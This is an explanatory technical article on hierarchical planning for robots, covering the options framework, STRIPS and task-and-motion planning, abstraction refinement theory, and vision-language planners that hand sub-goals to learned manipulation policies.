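# Hierarchical planning with sub-goals: how planners direct low-level policies, and how the combination fails

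## What is hierarchical planning with sub-goals?

Hierarchical planning with sub-goals controls a robot, or any other agent that has to act over many steps, by dividing the work between two levels. The upper level, the *planner*, takes in the task and the current scene and picks an intermediate target, the *sub-goal*. The lower level, the *low-level policy*, produces the movements to reach it. The planner then picks the next sub-goal, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The low-level policy can be a hand-written classical controller or a neural network trained on demonstrations. Most of the recent evidence on how well the method works comes from robot arms that move objects on a table.

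*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for robot arms, includes the example instruction "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". A planner splits it into two sub-goals, "put the carrot on the plate" and "put the spoon on the plate". Each takes a single pick-and-place action, in which the robot grasps one object, carries it and lets go. Pick-and-place is an example of a *skill*, a reusable low-level behaviour that achieves one kind of sub-goal.

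### States, observations, actions and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. Time is divided into discrete steps, and at each step the world is in some *state*. For the carrot task, the state is everything relevant about the scene, including the positions of the carrot, spoon and plate, the angle of every joint in the arm, and whether the gripper is holding something. The robot usually can't access the state directly. It gets an *observation*, typically a camera image, in which its arm may well hide the spoon. A simulator stores the true state, so researchers testing in simulation can check with a few lines of code whether the carrot is touching the plate. On a real table, a person or a program has to judge that from the image.

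An *action* is what the robot does in one step, such as a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives a probability for every available action, based on the current state or observation. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent tries to maximise its expected reward over time. If the carrot task gives a reward of 1 when both objects are on the plate and 0 otherwise, the robot can act for a very long time without any signal that it is doing well.

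The *horizon* is the length of a task, measured in either sub-goals or time steps. *LADDER* counts sub-goals, so the carrot-and-spoon task has a horizon of 2, and the benchmark's longest tasks have a horizon of 10. The WidowX, one of the benchmark's simulated arms, acts five times a second and has 100 time steps (20 seconds) per sub-goal, so the carrot-and-spoon task can last up to 200 time steps.

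### The two levels

Lecture notes from Stanford by Liu, *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual two-level form:

$$g_t \sim \pi_{\mathrm{HL}}(g \mid o_t, c)$$

for the planner, and for the low-level policy

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\mathrm{LL}}(a \mid o_t, g_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from". At each step $t$, the planner $\pi_{\mathrm{HL}}$ draws a sub-goal $g_t$ given the observation $o_t$ and the command $c$, which describes the whole task. The low-level policy $\pi_{\mathrm{LL}}$ draws an action $a_t$ given $o_t$ and $g_t$. It does not receive $c$, so while the robot is moving the carrot, the policy's input contains nothing about a spoon task.

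Chaining the two gives one policy over actions:

$$\pi(a \mid o, c) = \sum_g \pi_{\mathrm{LL}}(a \mid o, g)\, \pi_{\mathrm{HL}}(g \mid o, c)$$

Suppose the carrot lies to the left and the spoon to the right, and the planner picks the carrot first with probability 0.8. The low-level policy moves left with probability 0.9 when its sub-goal is the carrot and 0.1 when its sub-goal is the spoon. Then the robot first moves left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

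This sum only describes the moment of choosing, because the two levels normally run at different speeds. In Liu's example a robot controller needs actions 50 times a second, while a planning model may only need to run every few seconds. So the sub-goal stays fixed for a while. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a study from Google DeepMind, describe a control loop that covers most current systems:

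1. Take an observation, optionally convert it into a more useful form such as a text description, and add it to the planner's memory.
2. The planner produces a sub-goal from that memory and the task.
3. The low-level policy produces one action after another towards the sub-goal, with a fresh observation each time.
4. When a *termination condition* holds, go back to the first step.

The *interface* between the levels consists of the sub-goal passed down and any report of progress or failure passed back up. Very little information may need to pass between them. In *Dream What I Can* (2026), the two levels share only the planner's generated pictures of what the scene should look like next, so engineers can replace either level without changing the other.

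Liu says a sub-goal should be neither too hard for the low-level policy nor too detailed for the planner. "Tidy the kitchen" is probably too hard for a policy that only learned to move single objects. "Move the gripper two centimetres to the left" is easy to carry out, but a planner that gives such detailed commands is almost choosing the actions itself, so having two levels is no longer worthwhile.

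### Options

The formal account that much later work builds on is the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An *option* is a course of action that lasts for some variable number of steps. It has three parts, written $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. For the sub-goal "put the carrot on the plate" they could look like this:

- $I$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start. The carrot is within reach, the gripper is empty, and the plate has room.
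- $\pi$ is the policy that the robot follows while the option runs: reach, grasp, lift, carry, release.
- $\beta$, the termination condition, gives for every state the probability that the option stops there. It is 0 while the arm is on its way and 1 once the carrot is on the plate and the gripper has let go.

It would also make sense to set $\beta$ to 1 when the carrot has rolled off the table, since the policy can do nothing useful from there. Similarly, in Sutton and colleagues' example of a mobile robot docking with its battery charger, the option ends when the robot has docked or when the charger drops out of sight. An option can therefore end without succeeding, so something still has to check whether it succeeded.

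In the simplest kind of option, $\beta$ depends only on the current state, so the option can't be set to end after a fixed time. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose decisions can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. For example, a semi-Markov option can have a robot abandon the carrot after 100 failed steps.

In this framework, the planner corresponds to a *policy over options*, which picks an option from those available in the current state, runs it until it ends, and picks again. A single-step action counts as an option that always lasts one step. Because each option runs until it ends, the robot's behaviour depends on the running option as well as the current state. For example, when the gripper is empty and halfway between the carrot and the spoon, the right move depends on whether the robot is running the option for the carrot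 or the one for the spoon.

The main theorem is that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each choice takes a variable amount of time. Planning methods for such problems already existed, so a planner can use them to treat "put the carrot on the plate" as one move, even if it takes 40 steps on one attempt and 70 on the next. The planner needs a model of each option that predicts, for every state where the option can start, where it will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. If the models are correct, the plan's value is guaranteed to match the planner's calculation, but correct models are hard to get for a real gripper handling a slippery spoon.

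Hu and colleagues map current robot systems onto the same scheme. Their planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, and it serves as the policy over options. Their low-level policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions, and it serves as $\pi$. The termination condition is a timer or a success detector. Nothing in their loop corresponds to the initiation set, so the planner can issue any sentence in any scene, including "put the carrot on the plate" when there is no carrot.

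### From Shakey to vision-language models

The older systems had something like an initiation set. From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot that carried a television camera, moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Nilsson and Fikes introduced its planner in *STRIPS* (1970). STRIPS stored its knowledge of the world as logical statements, and described each action by a *precondition* that must hold before the action, a *delete list* of statements that stop being true, and an *add list* of statements that become true.

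*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) works through the task of fetching a box from the next room. STRIPS first tries to prove that the box is already in the robot's room, and fails. It then looks for an action that would help make this true, and finds "push the box through the door". That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this becomes the new sub-goal, which "go through the door" achieves. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. STRIPS finds its sub-goals by reasoning backwards from what the last action requires to what the robot can do now.

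Hand-written routines below the planner controlled Shakey's movements. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes five levels: the vehicle, low-level actions such as rolling and tilting the camera, intermediate actions such as pushing an object (with some error correction), the STRIPS planner, and an executive called PLANEX at the top. STRIPS had only a description of each routine's intended effects, so PLANEX checked at every step whether the plan so far had produced the expected results and whether the rest could still run. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that is supposed to push a box to a window and finds another box already there. PLANEX would use that box and continue with the plan.

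Hierarchical task networks, which planning researchers developed from the mid-1970s, put the hierarchy into the task description. Each compound task comes with ways of breaking it into simpler tasks, and the planner keeps breaking tasks down until only directly executable ones remain. For the carrot and the spoon, a person would write down in advance that "put X and Y on Z" consists of "put X on Z" and "put Y on Z".

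In reinforcement learning, both levels could learn. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, from the early 1990s, proposed a chain of managers that set tasks for sub-managers. Under *reward hiding*, a sub-manager is rewarded for doing what its manager asked, even if the request was a mistake. Under *information hiding*, a sub-manager doesn't learn what larger task its manager is pursuing, and the manager doesn't see how the sub-manager did the work. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system was slower at first than a learner without levels because it wasted many moves on impossible commands. It then became much faster at finding the goal, but Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the gap may not be reliable. The principles are still used, and leaving $c$ out of the low-level formula is an example of information hiding.

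Language models then took over the planner's job. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces this work from SayCan, which combined a language model's proposals with estimates of what the robot's skills could do in the scene, to Inner Monologue, which fed success detection, scene descriptions and human comments back into the language model. Both depended on a separate library of skills. Current systems use a VLM as the planner and often a single VLA as the low-level policy. Hu and colleagues list Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 among them. In *HiVLA* (2026), the planner gives the low-level policy a short instruction and a box drawn around the target object in the image. Modern planners need no hand-written operators, because the VLM already has general knowledge about objects such as carrots and plates, but they also lack the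 explicit preconditions that the operators contained.

### Why split the task

One reason to plan with sub-goals is that it shortens the search. If a robot has 4 possible moves at each step and the task takes 12 steps, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, possible sequences. If the task splits into three independent pieces of 4 steps, there are only 3 × 256 = 768 sequences to consider. Craig Knoblock's 1991 paper *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that hierarchy reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, under strong assumptions that few real problems meet. Roughly, the planner must never have to revise the upper-level plan because of something it discovers lower down. The pieces aren't independent if, for example, the carrot lands in the middle of a small plate and leaves no room for the spoon.

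Sutton and colleagues show how sub-goals can speed up planning in a small grid world of four rooms joined by hallways. When the planner used single-cell moves, its estimates of how good each cell is became accurate one cell further from the goal per round of computation. With options of the form "go to this hallway", every cell had an accurate estimate after two rounds. This was a favourable case because the goal was itself a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, and the planner needed the single-cell moves too. They also note that extra options can slow planning, for example when there are too many to consider.

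The other reason is reuse. Ten objects and one plate make ten single-object tasks, but someone could ask for 1,023 different sets of those objects. *LADDER* starts from the problem that nobody can collect demonstrations for every combination, so a robot has to build long tasks out of skills that it learned one at a time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, distinguishes two properties that make this possible. *Modularity* means that one can reuse the solution to a subtask without caring how it works inside, and *compositionality* means that one can recombine such solutions to solve harder problems. The drawback is rigidity. The survey's example is a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door. A push and a jiggle would have worked, but the planner has no way to request them.

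### The end-to-end alternative

An *end-to-end policy* is a single trained network that maps observations and the full instruction directly to actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, c)$$

Researchers also call it a flat policy. *BagelVLA* (2026) describes conventional VLAs as networks that get the whole instruction at every step, with no separate component to track the task's current stage. Once the carrot is on the plate, the instruction is still "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate", and the network has to infer from the image that the spoon comes next.

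Some designs fall in between. *BagelVLA* is a single network that writes the current subtask as text, predicts an image of the result, and then produces the action. It has sub-goals but no separate planner that could be replaced.

In principle, an end-to-end policy can perform as well as a hierarchy. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do just as well with single-step actions as with options, and that a fixed set of options can even rule out the best behaviour. Hu and colleagues accept that a robot with a perfect vision-language-action model (VLA) would have almost no use for a planner. In practice, they expect a VLA to carry out short commands accurately but to be unreliable on long ones, and their argument for a hierarchy depends on that gap.

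## How does a planner hand sub-goals to a classical controller?

A classical controller can move a robot arm along a given path to within a few millimetres, but it can't choose the path or interpret an instruction such as "Put the crackers on the tray." The planner above it therefore has to turn the instruction into joint angles. It usually starts with a sequence of symbolic actions, such as picking up and putting down, and then looks for positions and movements that make the sequence physically possible. Sometimes none exist, and much of the theory of hierarchical planning deals with the consequences.

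### Pick and Place as symbolic operators

The operators that STRIPS introduced, with their preconditions, delete lists and add lists, are still a standard way to describe actions in symbols. Knoblock (1993), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives the rule for applying one. A state $S$ is a set of statements that are true. An operator with preconditions $P$, delete list $D$ and add list $A$ may run only if every precondition holds in $S$, and the new state is

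$$S' = (S \setminus D) \cup A$$

In words, remove the deleted statements and then put in the added ones. For a robot with one gripper, Pick and Place can look like this:

| | Pick(x, s): lift x off surface s | Place(x, s): put x down on surface s |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | On(x, s), HandEmpty | Holding(x) |
| Delete list | On(x, s), HandEmpty | Holding(x) |
| Add list | Holding(x) | On(x, s), HandEmpty |

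Suppose a packet of crackers and a soda can are on a table, and the goal is On(crackers, tray). The starting state is {On(crackers, table), On(can, table), HandEmpty}. Both preconditions of Pick(crackers, table) hold, and applying it gives {On(can, table), Holding(crackers)}. Place(crackers, tray) can now run, and gives {On(can, table), On(crackers, tray), HandEmpty}. This state contains the goal, so the two-step plan is valid.

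These operators contain nothing about how the arm moves. Suppose the can stands so close to the crackers that the gripper's fingers don't fit between them. The set of true statements is the same as before, so the plan is still valid in symbols, but the robot can't carry it out. The tray might also be too full, or out of the arm's reach. More awkwardly, the robot can carry out Pick in a way that makes Place impossible. If the tray is under a low shelf, the robot can easily grip the packet from above, but it then can't slide the packet under the shelf with its hand on top.

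One could add a precondition such as Graspable(x). Something would then have to decide when it is true, and that depends on the exact positions of the packet and the can, the width of the gripper and the direction of approach. *Task and motion planning* (TAMP) deals with this by searching for the symbolic actions and the collision-free movements together. Its operators carry geometric parameters as well as names:

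- Pick(x, g, p, q) has the robot pick up object x, which is at pose p (a position and an orientation), using grasp g, with the arm in configuration q (a set of joint angles). Besides an empty hand, it requires that configuration q really puts the gripper at grasp g on the object, without hitting anything.
- Place(x, g, p, s, q) has the robot put x down at pose p on surface s. It requires that the robot is holding x with grasp g, that configuration q brings the object to pose p without a collision, and that the object will stay there when the gripper lets go.

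### TiPToP: from two images to a list of joint angles

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a TAMP system that takes a pair of camera images and a sentence and produces a complete arm movement. Its perception relies on networks that other groups had already trained. It uses no robot demonstrations, yet it completed more tasks than a leading VLA in the paper's comparison. The running example is "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, some similar-looking snacks and a can of Sprite that blocks every grasp on the left packet.

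**Depth.** The robot looks at the scene once, with a stereo camera on its wrist. A network called FoundationStereo compares the left and right images and estimates how far away each pixel is. This gives a cloud of 3D points measured from the camera, and the planner needs them measured from the robot's base, so TiPToP converts each point:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} = G\,C\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{camera}}$$

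Here the matrix $C$ gives the camera's position and orientation on the gripper, which come from calibration, and the matrix $G$ describes where the gripper is, which comes from the joint angles. Shen and colleagues preferred this network to the camera's own software because it did better on transparent surfaces and on shiny ones like a soda can.

**Grasps.** A second network, M2T2, takes the whole point cloud as input and outputs ranked grasps, each a position and orientation for the gripper. In this scene it finds grasps for the trays, the can and only one of the two packets. If M2T2 finds no grasps for an object, the planner uses a simple routine that samples grasps from above. Neither method guarantees collision-free grasps.

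**The goal.** TiPToP queries a VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, once. The VLM labels the objects, draws boxes around them and translates the instruction into a symbolic goal:

$$\text{On}(\text{crackers}_{\text{right}}, \text{tray}_{\text{right}}) \wedge \text{On}(\text{crackers}_{\text{left}}, \text{tray}_{\text{left}})$$

It has to recognise which packets contain peanut butter crackers and to understand that "each tray" means one packet per tray. The goal doesn't mention the can.

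A segmentation network then outlines each object, and TiPToP builds a solid shape for it from the matching 3D points. By default this is the convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses the points. A convex hull is quick to compute and usually larger than the object, which is safe for avoiding collisions. It fits a banana poorly because it fills in the curve. The hulls of two objects can also overlap when the objects don't touch, so the planner ignores overlaps present at the start.

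**Plan skeletons.** A symbolic planner now lists sequences of actions that would reach the goal, leaving the geometric values open. Shen and colleagues call such a sequence a *plan skeleton*. For one packet it has four actions, with a question mark on each value still to be found:

1. MoveFree: move the empty gripper from the starting configuration to ?q₁ along the path ?τ₁.
2. Pick: with the arm at ?q₁, take the crackers from their present pose using grasp ?g.
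3. MoveHolding: carry the crackers from ?q₁ to ?q₂ along the path ?τ₂.
4. Place: with the arm at ?q₂, set the crackers down on the tray at pose ?p₁, still using grasp ?g.

The same ?g appears in the last three actions, so a grasp must work for picking up, carrying and putting down. This rules out grasps that don't work at the low shelf. The planner produces many skeletons. The short ones take the two packets straight to the trays, and longer ones also move the can.

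**Optimisation.** For each skeleton, a program called cuTAMP fills in the open values many times, sampling a grasp and a spot on the tray at random and computing arm configurations to match. Each result is a complete candidate solution, called a *particle*. For tasks with several steps, most particles are unusable at first because something collides or tips over. cuTAMP ranks the skeletons by how promising their initial particles look, then adjusts all the particles of one skeleton at once on a graphics processor, shifting placements and arm configurations to reduce collisions, unstable placements and impossible reaches. It stops when enough particles satisfy every constraint, and otherwise goes on to the next skeleton.

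The skeletons that pick up the left packet directly fail here because the can blocks every grasp. cuTAMP eventually reaches a longer skeleton that first moves the can elsewhere on the table, and finds particles that work. It moves the can because the plans that left it alone failed, not because anyone specified that the can was a problem. However, optimisation can fail even when a skeleton is feasible, so a planner like this can also discard one that would have worked.

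**Motion planning.** Once the planner has chosen where the arm should be at each pick and place, a motion planner, cuRobo, computes timed paths between those positions. Some particles that passed the earlier checks fail here, partly because cuTAMP represents shapes as spheres and cuRobo uses boxes. TiPToP therefore tries many particles and, as a last resort, loosens the collision threshold.

**Tracking.** What finally crosses the interface is a list that gives joint positions, joint velocities and a gripper command for every moment of the movement. The controller turns it into a motor torque $\tau$ for each joint:

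$$\tau = k\,(q^{*} - q) + d\,(v^{*} - v) + c$$

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint from its actual angle $q$ towards the desired angle $q^{*}$, and the second damps the difference between the actual speed $v$ and the desired speed $v^{*}$. The constants $k$ and $d$ set the strength of each. The last term, $c$, compensates for the arm's motion, weight and inertia. Shen and colleagues wrote this controller because the existing open-source ones weren't accurate enough. It keeps the gripper within 5 millimetres of the planned path at high speed, and they warn that errors of less than a centimetre can ruin a grasp.

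The controller corrects errors in the joint angles, but the system does not observe the table again. This is *open-loop* execution, whereas *closed-loop* execution adjusts to new observations along the way. If the packet slips out of the gripper, the arm still moves to the tray and opens its fingers there. Missed and slipped grasps caused over half of the failures in Shen and colleagues' own audit, and they propose running perception and planning again after every pick-and-place. TiPToP can report failure before the arm moves if it finds no plan within its limit of 30 to 60 seconds, but the planner gets no feedback during the movement.

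Because the system observes the scene only once, it also has to finish perception and planning before it acts. Across six timed tasks, these steps took between 7 and 21 seconds. In one task, where an obstacle blocked a medicine bottle, they took 16 of the task's 31 seconds.

New skills can be added in the same operator format. To teach TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard, Shen and colleagues wrote an operator, Wipe. Its preconditions are that the robot holds an eraser and that the target is a surface, and its effect is that the surface is clean. They also added two new predicates and a wiping routine. The symbolic planner then automatically included the step of picking up the eraser first. The extension took less than a day.

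### When can an abstract plan be refined?

The skeletons that ignored the can were abstract plans with no concrete version. Planning researchers have met this problem since ABSTRIPS, a 1974 successor to STRIPS. ABSTRIPS ignored some preconditions, found a plan, then restored the preconditions and inserted extra steps to satisfy them. Filling in an abstract plan this way is called *refinement*. Helmert points out in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006) that with a badly chosen abstraction, meeting the conditions of the first abstract step can be harder than solving the original problem.

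A well-behaved abstraction has what Knoblock called the *ordered monotonicity property*, which means that every refinement of every abstract plan leaves unchanged the statements that the abstract plan established. In his example, a robot moves boxes between rooms. The abstract plan settles which box goes where and ignores the doors, and the refinement adds steps that open doors. Opening a door doesn't move a box, so the refinement can't undo the abstract plan. If the goal is to have a certain door open, the same abstraction is a bad one because the door is no longer a detail. Knoblock's program ALPINE therefore builds a separate hierarchy for each problem, in a few seconds at most.

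Ordered monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) describes a property that does. Under the *downward refinement property*, if a problem has a concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one, so the planner never has to go back and look for a different abstract plan. The linear search in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* relies on this property, among other strong assumptions. The crackers task lacks the property because it has a concrete solution, but its short skeletons can't be refined into one.

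### What a failed refinement costs

Bergmann and Wilke's *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* uses the example of a counter that has to go from 0 to 8 by single increments, in a domain with many other available actions. If there are 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10⁸ sequences of 8 actions to search without abstraction. An abstract planner can instead describe the counter as low (0 to 3), medium (4 to 7) or high (8 to 11), and plan to go from low to medium and then to high. This leaves two searches of 4 steps each, with 2 × 10⁴ = 20,000 sequences in total, or 5,000 times fewer. Splitting the search this way is safe because the abstract plan can certainly be refined.

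Suppose another task of the same size has 100 abstract plans, only one of which can be refined. A planner that tries them in random order goes through 49.5 bad plans on average before it finds the good one. If every search is counted at its full size, the total is 50.5 × 20,000, or about 1 million sequences. This is about 50 times as many as with guaranteed refinement, but still far fewer than 100 million.

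Hierarchy no longer reduces the amount of search if the abstract plan also splits the task unevenly. Suppose it leaves one search of 1 step and another of 7. The planner then has to search about 10 million sequences for each abstract plan, or about 505 million for 50.5 plans. That is five times as many as it would search without a hierarchy.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, extend this to hierarchies with several levels. In their model, every plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level down, and each plan can be refined with probability $p$. They assume that at least one path leads all the way down and that the gaps in a plan can be filled independently. The cost depends on how quickly the planner recognises a dead end. In their calculation, each plan inside a dead-end branch leads on average to $pB$ more plans to examine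 one level below. With $B = 10$ there are three cases:

- If $p = 1$, there are no dead ends, and the work can grow in simple proportion to the length of the final plan.
- If $p = 0.05$, then $pB = 0.5$. Most abstract plans are useless, but the dead ends peter out after a level or two, so the work grows at about the same rate as with $p = 1$.
- If $p = 0.5$, then $pB = 5$. A dead end leads to 5 plans, then 25, then 125, and the work grows exponentially with the number of levels.

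This bad region covers everything between $1/B$ and 1. Since $B$ is usually large, Bacchus and Yang expect a hierarchy with unreliable refinement to fall into it.

Their formula seems to overstate the trouble when $p$ is high, because it uses the same $p$ for plans inside a branch already known to be a dead end. If $p = 0.9$ and $B = 10$, a refinable plan is a dead end only when all ten of its refinements are, which has a chance of about one in ten billion if they fail independently. The planner would therefore detect almost every dead end at once. The growth is much more plausible when refinements fail together. The soda can spoils every grasp on the left packet for the same reason, and a planner that doesn't recognise this could try them all. Experiments do support the practical conclusion. Bacchus and Yang report that in tests with ABSTRIPS and a later planner, ABTWEAK, abstraction made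 search more efficient only where most abstract plans could be refined, and sometimes made it less efficient elsewhere.

They also find that, for a given set of probabilities, likely failures are usually better placed near the top of the hierarchy, where little work has gone into the plan. TiPToP's ranking of skeletons by their first random particles has a similar benefit, since it does a quick, rough check before the slower optimisation.

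### Guaranteed refinement can still be exponentially worse

A hierarchy with the downward refinement property can still make planning very inefficient. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) construct a problem where this happens even though the planner never has to backtrack.

Consider a cupboard with two doors, both shut. A robot has to photograph it with both doors shut and put a plate inside, which requires both doors to be open. If the abstract plan starts with the photograph, the full plan has four steps: take the photograph, open one door, open the other, and put in the plate. If the abstract plan starts with the plate and the planner adds the photograph at the end, the full plan has six steps: open both doors, put in the plate, shut both doors, and take the photograph. Both abstract plans can be refined, so no failure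 prompts the planner to revise the longer one.

In the full problem, the doors are themselves like the photograph and the plate. Changing one needs two further things to be in one state, and changing the other needs them in the opposite state, and so on down. The good order deals with each layer once. The bad order deals with each layer twice, so the plan length $L_n$ for $n$ statements follows

$$L_n = 2 + 2L_{n-2}, \qquad L_2 = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_n = 2^{n/2+1} - 2$$

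For 20 statements, the good hierarchy gives a plan of 20 steps and the bad one gives 2,046. For 40 statements, the good hierarchy's plan has 40 steps and the bad one's has more than two million.

ALPINE can produce either hierarchy, because both meet its criterion. HIGHPOINT, Bacchus and Yang's improved version of ALPINE, selects for a high chance of refinement, but here the chance is 1 for both. A planner without a hierarchy solves the problem quickly if it follows the simple rule of reusing actions already in the plan. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that choosing the best of the hierarchies ALPINE could produce is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. They built their problem to make a point and still regard abstraction as a powerful tool in many cases.

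### Sound abstractions

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) works out what the two levels must have in common so that refinement never needs backtracking. It describes each level with its own logical theory and connects the two with a *refinement mapping*, which assigns a small program of low-level actions to every high-level action and a low-level condition to every high-level statement. In its delivery company example, "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature", and "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed".

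The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every world that the low-level theory allows has a high-level counterpart. In the two counterparts the same high-level statements hold and the same high-level actions are possible, and this stays true after every action. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that this amounts to three conditions:

1. The high-level facts about the starting situation, once translated, hold at the low level.
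2. Preconditions are exact. After any sequence of high-level actions, however the agent carried them out, the precondition of the next action holds if and only if some way of running its program exists.
3. Effects are exact. Every way of running the program changes the high-level statements just as the high-level theory describes.

Under these conditions, a planner that has found a high-level plan can refine its actions one at a time without needing to revise earlier choices. If the low level has complete information, this always yields a concrete plan. If it doesn't, a refinement still exists, but the right one may depend on facts that nobody knows yet.

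In the delivery example, a shipment has to travel from a warehouse to a café, taking route A to a junction and then either route B or route C. Route B passes through a place that express shipments must avoid, and this shipment is express. The high-level theory has a rule that priority shipments can't take route B, but it doesn't specify whether this one is a priority. It therefore implies that A followed by C will work, but leaves open whether A followed by B will. The abstraction is sound because everything it implies holds on the actual roads, but it isn't complete because it lacks the low-level fact that rules out route B.

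The simple Pick operator for the crackers violates the second condition. Its preconditions, On(crackers, table) and HandEmpty, both hold even when the can leaves no room for the gripper. A sound version would need a precondition that is true exactly when a usable grasp exists. The low-shelf example violates the condition too, because the grasp used for Pick determines whether Place is possible. Fixing this would require several versions of Pick, such as one from above and one from the side, with Place requiring the right one. TiPToP keeps its symbolic operators simple and uses the optimiser to check each skeleton for suitable grasps.

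## How does a planner hand sub-goals to a learned policy?

A learned policy needs far less from the planner than TiPToP's controller did. TiPToP sent a joint position for every moment of the movement, whereas a VLA can generate the movement from a sentence and camera images. The planner no longer has to compute grasps and paths, but it also hasn't checked that a suitable movement exists. Most systems therefore observe the scene again during the task and choose the next sub-goal based on what they see.

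### One cycle of the loop

In the control loop that Hu and colleagues describe, the planner chooses each sub-goal from a memory of the observations so far, instead of only the latest one:

$$m_t = \mathrm{mem}(\phi(o_1), \dots, \phi(o_t))$$

Here $\phi$ is the function that processes each observation before it enters the memory. With the instruction "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate", one cycle could go like this:

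1. The camera takes a picture. The carrot and the spoon are on the table, and the plate and the gripper are empty.
2. The system converts the picture into text, such as "carrot left of plate, spoon right of plate, gripper empty".
3. It adds this description to the memory.
4. The VLM takes the instruction and the memory and outputs "put the carrot on the plate".
5. The VLA takes this sentence and fresh images, and moves the arm.
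6. After six seconds a timer runs out, and the loop returns to step 1.

If the new picture shows the carrot on the plate, the VLM can go on to the spoon. If the carrot has slipped out of the gripper, the VLM can output the same sentence again.

In Hu and colleagues' tests on tabletop tasks, results improved markedly when the VLM first drew boxes around the objects and then used them to write the description in step 2, even though the picture already contains everything in the description. They suspect that VLMs tend to ignore images as tasks get harder. Adding the simulator's record of which objects were touching helped even more, but a real robot doesn't have that record.

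The planner did about as well with one step of history as with three steps, five steps or the whole episode. This makes sense for the carrot and the spoon, since one picture shows what is left to do, but it probably wouldn't hold for every task. In one *LADDER* task, the robot has to put a spoon on a cloth, then in a pot, then back on the cloth. The spoon is on the cloth after both the first and last sub-goals, so a single picture can't show whether the robot has finished.

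For step 4, Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of VLM from the same family. Size made little difference, but results improved when the VLM reasoned at length before answering, especially on long tasks.

### Planning, triggering, verification and recovery

The timer in step 6 only interrupts the policy. It gives no information about whether the carrot reached the plate. A success detector does both jobs at once, so "termination condition" can refer to either kind of mechanism. *LADDER* separates them and describes each system by four decisions:

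- Planning: how does the system break the instruction into sub-goals, and how far ahead?
- Triggering: what interrupts the current sub-goal?
- Verification: how does the system check whether the robot achieved it?
- Recovery: what happens if it didn't?

The benchmark compares existing systems with simple variants built for the benchmark. VoLo sends sentences to a VLA. CaP-X and GPT-Policy have no VLA and instead call motion primitives, which are hand-written routines such as "grasp at this pose".

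| System | Planning | Triggering | Verification | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer variant | List of sentences, written once | Fixed number of steps | None | Go on to the next sub-goal |
| Gripper variant with a check | List of sentences, written once | Gripper opens after a sustained close | VLM checks the image | Retry |
| VoLo | List of sentences, revised on the way | Fixed number of steps | VLM checks the image | Replan |
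| CaP-X | Python program | Program ends | VLM checks the image | Write a new program |
| GPT-Policy | Next call only | Routine ends | VLM checks the image | Choose another call |
| TiPToP | Symbolic goal | None | None | None |

On the WidowX arm, the timer variant moves to the next sub-goal after 27 steps, or 5.4 seconds. This is the median time the same policy needed per sub-goal when the simulator ended each one at exactly the right moment, so about half of the sub-goals the policy completed under those ideal conditions took longer than the timer allows.

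The gripper trigger works because a hand that closes for a while and then opens has usually let go of something. The carrot might have landed beside the plate, so the VLM then checks the latest image against the sub-goal. If the check fails, the robot normally tries again at once. *LADDER* makes an exception for interchangeable objects. For "put both corn cobs on the cloth", a failed attempt goes to the back of the queue so that one difficult cob doesn't use up all the time.

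### What a sub-goal can look like

Most of these planners output sentences. A VLM can write them without extra training, and a person can read them in a log. "Put the carrot on the plate" specifies the object and the result, but not how to move the object. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A sentence is also ambiguous when there are two carrots on the table, and useless when the policy never learned the object's name.

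Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained a VLA to accept a wider range of commands, including subtasks ("reach for the carrot") and small motions ("move left") as well as whole tasks. A motion command works even if the policy has never seen a carrot, but it leaves out the target, so the planner has to follow the arm closely and issue the next command at the right time.

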